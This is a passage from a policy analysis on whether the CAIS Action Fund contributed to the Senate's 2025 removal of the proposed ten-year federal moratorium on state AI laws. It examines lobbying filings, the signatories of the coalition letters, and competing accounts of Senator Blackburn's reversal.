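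In *As Washington debates major tech and AI policy changes*, Issue One, a political reform group that criticised the moratorium, counted $36 million in federal lobbying by eight companies in the first half of 2025: Alphabet, ByteDance, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Snap and X. By that count, they spent about $320,000 for each day Congress was in session, about as much as CAIS AF reportedly spent in-house in the entire year.

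Issue One accused "Big Tech" of pushing the moratorium to "cash in on years of lobbying". The total doesn't show that all eight companies pushed for it. Axios reported that Anthropic's second-quarter lobbying included the AI provisions of the reconciliation bill. Anthropic's chief executive had publicly argued against the moratorium that June, so at least one of the larger sums in the table probably paid for some lobbying against it.

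Anthropic's filings also show why a rise in spending is poor evidence of work on one bill. The company reported spending $360,000 on lobbying in the first quarter of 2025 and $920,000 in the second, when the moratorium came before Congress. But it spent even more in the third quarter, $1.01 million, after the Senate had removed the provision, and $840,000 in the fourth. It spent more than $3.5 million in the first half of 2026, compared with $3.1 million in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The moratorium may explain part of the first increase, but Anthropic was expanding its lobbying generally.

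The number of lobbyists was just as lopsided. *Generative Influence* (2026), by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, counted more than 3,500 people who reported lobbying on AI issues in 2025, including 91 for the US Chamber of Commerce, 63 for Microsoft and 55 for Meta. The count used a broad definition that included data centres and self-driving vehicles, so many of these people may not have worked on the moratorium. Still, Encode's two lobbyists, and any that CAIS AF had, were among a very large number of people lobbying on AI.

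The moratorium failed despite the companies' spending, and Issue One credited "pushback from civil society groups and key lawmakers". Issue One was itself a participant, however, and lobbying reports can't test its judgement, because they record contacts and costs but not whether anyone changed a senator's mind. CAIS AF may therefore have had some influence despite its small budget, but a report confirming that it lobbied on H.R. 1 wouldn't show that it did.

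## Where the Action Fund stood in the coalition

Organisations that sign a coalition letter publicly support or oppose a bill, which they don't have to do in a lobbying report. Between 19 May and 30 June 2025, opponents of the moratorium sent Congress three letters, each signed by many organisations. Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) signed all three, but neither CAIS nor CAIS AF signed any.

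### The three coalition letters

Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, led the first letter, which the National Consumer Law Center published as *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). It went to House leaders on 19 May, three days before the House passed H.R. 1. About 140 organisations signed it, including trade unions, civil rights groups, musicians' associations and consumer groups. They asked Congress to reject the moratorium outright.

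Their main argument was about accountability. They wrote that under the moratorium, even a company that deliberately designed an algorithm to cause foreseeable harm would not have to answer to lawmakers or the public. Most of their examples were harms already happening: chatbots having sexual conversations with minors, biased decisions about health care, and deepfake images of women and girls. They also claimed that holding companies responsible helps a new technology spread, as it had with the car, because people adopt what they trust.

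In one sentence of the letter, the signatories warned that unregulated AI could help someone attack critical infrastructure or produce biological weapons. That sentence was closer to CAIS AF's concerns than the rest of the letter, because preventing malicious use of AI is one of the group's stated priorities.

On 25 June Demand Progress (2025) sent the Senate a second letter with the same title and most of the same text. New passages called the BEAD condition "budgetary blackmail" and ruled out any compromise: "there is no version of this AI moratorium that makes it acceptable". The list of signatories barely changed, but it gained the Tech Oversight Project and the Center for American Progress Action Fund, which is unrelated to CAIS AF despite the similar name. Because the second letter largely renewed the first, CAIS AF's absence from both is only slightly more informative than its absence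 from one.

The letter of 30 June responded to the Blackburn-Cruz deal of the night before. Common Sense Media, a children's media group, led it with Encode, the Young People's Alliance and ARI, and more than 130 organisations took part. They asked the Senate to strike the moratorium. Like the Institute for Law & AI, they argued that the burden test would undo the exemptions for child safety and digital imitation. They added that temporary moratoria can easily become permanent. They also thought the plan would fail to end the patchwork of state laws, because many states would turn down a share of $500 million and keep their own.

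This third letter did not mention catastrophic risk. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from AI, signed it anyway. So did the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which readers could confuse with CAIS because of its name.

### The letters from state officials

In May, 40 state attorneys general warned Congress in a separate letter that the moratorium would be "sweeping and wholly destructive" of reasonable state efforts to prevent harm, as quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*. They pointed out that both Republican and Democratic legislatures had passed the laws at stake. Their examples included laws on sexually explicit AI images, rent-setting algorithms and automated phone scams, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*.

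On 3 June, 260 state lawmakers expressed "strong opposition" to the provision, according to The National Law Review's *State Lawmakers Oppose Proposed 10 Year Freeze on AI Laws + Regulations* (2025). MacKenzie reported in *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption* that they came from all 50 states and included 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent. The lawmakers objected that a ten-year freeze would halt laws protecting consumers, patients and artists, and would keep states from responding as the technology changed.

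ARI organised the lawmakers' letter, according to StateScoop's *Coalition of state lawmakers again urges Congress to reject AI preemption proposal*. An outside group can therefore organise a letter that only officeholders sign. CAIS AF could have helped in the same way, but there is no evidence that it did.

Seventeen Republican governors followed on 27 June, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas (Arkansas Governor's Office, *Sanders Leads Republican Governors to Call on Congress*). They supported the rest of H.R. 1 and President Trump's goal of American dominance in AI, but wanted Congress to remove the moratorium. They wrote that Congress was stripping states of their power to protect people without a proper public debate, and in favour of federal rules that did not yet exist.

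The governors did not mention broadband money, although rural Republican states depended on it most. Obsolete put Montana's BEAD allocation at 22 per cent of its state budget and New York's at 0.3 per cent. Montana's governor signed the letter, as did Bill Lee of Tennessee, Blackburn's home state.

### What a missing signature shows

The table compares CAIS and CAIS AF with four other organisations that work on AI policy.

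| Organisation | 19 May | 25 June | 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encode | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| ARI | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Future of Life Institute | No | No | Signed |
| Institute for Law & AI | No | No | No |
| CAIS | No | No | No |
| CAIS AF | No | No | No |

An organisation that did not sign a letter may not have been invited to, and its staff may have been talking to senators privately. Before FLI had signed any of the three letters, Obsolete described it as lobbying against the moratorium. The Institute for Law & AI signed none of them, yet opponents relied heavily on its legal analysis in the last two days.

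However, both of those organisations left other public evidence of their work, while nothing comparable from CAIS AF has come to light. The institute published its analyses. FLI released a video advertisement against preemption and its staff gave interviews, including one in which its chief lobbyist complained that a nail salon would have more rules to follow than an AI company (Future of Life Institute, *Senate Rejects Ban on AI Regulation*, 2025).

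CAIS AF may have stayed off Demand Progress' letter because its signatories included Greenpeace USA, the Southern Poverty Law Center and several large unions. A nonpartisan group trying to win over Republicans might not have wanted to appear beside them. But ARI also works with both parties, and it signed. Politics is an even weaker explanation for CAIS AF's absence from the 30 June letter, which had conservative signatories such as the Institute for Family Studies and the Center for Arizona Policy. That letter came together in about a day, though, so a small organisation could have missed it.

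The CAIS Action Fund says on its website that it works with civil society groups to build support for bipartisan AI policy. Its absence from all three letters is therefore a little more surprising, but the description is too general to show that the group normally signs such letters.

CAIS AF is not known to have signed any other letter against the moratorium, although nobody keeps a complete register of them. *The Leadership Conference Letter With 50+ Signatures to U.S. Senate*, from the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, lists neither CAIS nor CAIS AF among its signatories. Neither group signed a letter that Common Sense Media, Encode and others sent after the vote, urging congressional leaders not to revive the moratorium. ARI and FLI did not sign that letter either, so even committed opponents did not sign every letter.

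Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee also collected criticism of the moratorium from outside groups. Their first list quotes Encode, and *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment* quotes ARI. Neither includes CAIS AF. The Democrats chose these samples for effect, so being left out of them is weaker evidence than being left out of a signature list.

### Staff who moved to Encode

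CAIS AF's closest known link to the coalition is through Encode. The two organisations worked together on SB 1047, and Nathan Calvin led that work for CAIS AF before he moved to Encode, according to Encode's *Nathan Calvin*. Brian McGrail later moved from CAIS AF to Encode too. The Berkman Klein Center's *Brian McGrail* lists him as policy lead and senior counsel at CAIS AF for an event on 5 November 2025. By July 2026 he was senior policy counsel at Encode.

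If the event listing was up to date, McGrail still worked at CAIS AF four months after the Senate vote and did not work on Encode's campaign as a member of Encode's staff. Encode credits its co-executive directors, Sunny Gandhi and Adam Billen, with helping to defeat preemption, and neither man's biography mentions a job at CAIS AF. The two organisations hire from the same small field and probably agree on much, but that doesn't make Encode's campaign a joint one.

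### Why the moratorium fell

Most accounts of the defeat focus on Blackburn's decision to abandon her deal with Cruz on Monday 30 June. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* cites Politico's reporting that she had agreed to the deal partly because she thought it would help her Kids Online Safety Act through Cruz's committee. Two kinds of pressure then reached her within about a day.

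The Institute for Law & AI argued that the deal would not do what Blackburn wanted, and advocacy groups took this argument to the Senate leadership on Monday. According to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025), the groups pointed to a loophole that they said would end Tennessee's protections for children and artists. This fits Blackburn's own explanation that the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most" (quoted in *Senate Strikes Potential AI Moratorium*).

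The other pressure came from the populist right. Steve Bannon, a podcaster and former Trump adviser, and the conservative activist Mike Davis reportedly called Blackburn's office to change her mind. Davis had already gone on Bannon's show to urge viewers to call their senators about what he called an "AI amnesty" for large technology companies, according to the Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025). Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* reports that the compromise floundered after Bannon and others contacted Blackburn's office. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who first proposed a moratorium in 2024, told the Associated Press that Republican hostility to Big Tech was "the differentiating factor".

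Davis also said he had texted Trump advising him to stay neutral. Davis is the only source for this, but Trump did stay vague in public. Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025) reported that he never said anything specific about the ban, although Cruz told the Senate that Trump had praised the deal.

These two explanations are hard to separate because both kinds of pressure came on the same day and reinforced each other. The legal analysis gave Blackburn a respectable reason to withdraw, and the calls from Bannon's circle made it harder for her to stay. Her public statement doesn't show which mattered more, since a senator who had given in to pressure would probably also have cited the text.

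State officials probably mattered more to the wider Republican split than to Blackburn's final decision. Lee signed the governors' letter on 27 June, but Blackburn still made her deal with Cruz two days later. By then, other Republicans were also in revolt. The Texas Tribune (2025) described Democrats and hardline Republicans joining forces against the moratorium before the deal, and Woolf names Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson among the Republican senators who rebelled. Blackburn's reversal could be decisive only because the others had already made the vote close. Sanders called the result "a monumental win for state leaders" (Arkansas Governor's Office, *Following Calls from Sanders, AI Regulatory Moratorium Removed*), but she was claiming some of the credit for herself.

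In November 2025, the Center for American Progress argued that the moratorium failed because of how its drafters had adapted it to the reconciliation rules, not because nearly every senator opposed it. This is compatible with the other accounts. The link to BEAD gave people with little interest in AI a reason to fight the moratorium. The signatories of the 30 June letter included two organisations that work on internet access, the National Digital Inclusion Alliance and the fibre network Link Oregon.

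The account that gives AI safety groups the most credit is from Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy. It reported that Blackburn might not have changed her mind without the work of "Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation, LawAI and others". Even so, it judged the result more a victory for anti-tech groups than for AI safety, because Blackburn had accepted the compromise while she believed it protected children and artists. It guessed that a moratorium aimed only at laws like SB 1047 would have passed.

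Nobody can test that guess, but the terms of the deal support it, since Blackburn obtained no exemption for laws on catastrophic risk. *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, takes a similar view. He wrote that all the important opposition was Republican and that hardly anyone voiced fears of catastrophe, though he presumed that such fears had a large influence in the background. Catastrophic risk, in which CAIS AF specialises, was not the concern that publicly moved Blackburn, the deciding senator.

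None of these accounts credits CAIS AF. Woolf quotes people from three groups that want safeguards on AI (ARI, the AI Policy Network and the Alliance for Secure AI) but no one from CAIS AF. The Future of Life Institute thanked the moratorium's "vocal opponents" without naming CAIS AF, but this means little because it did not single out Encode or ARI either. Transformer's omission means more, because it follows AI safety groups closely and was trying to assign credit among them. Its "and others" could include CAIS AF, or any of the dozens of other groups that worked against the moratorium.
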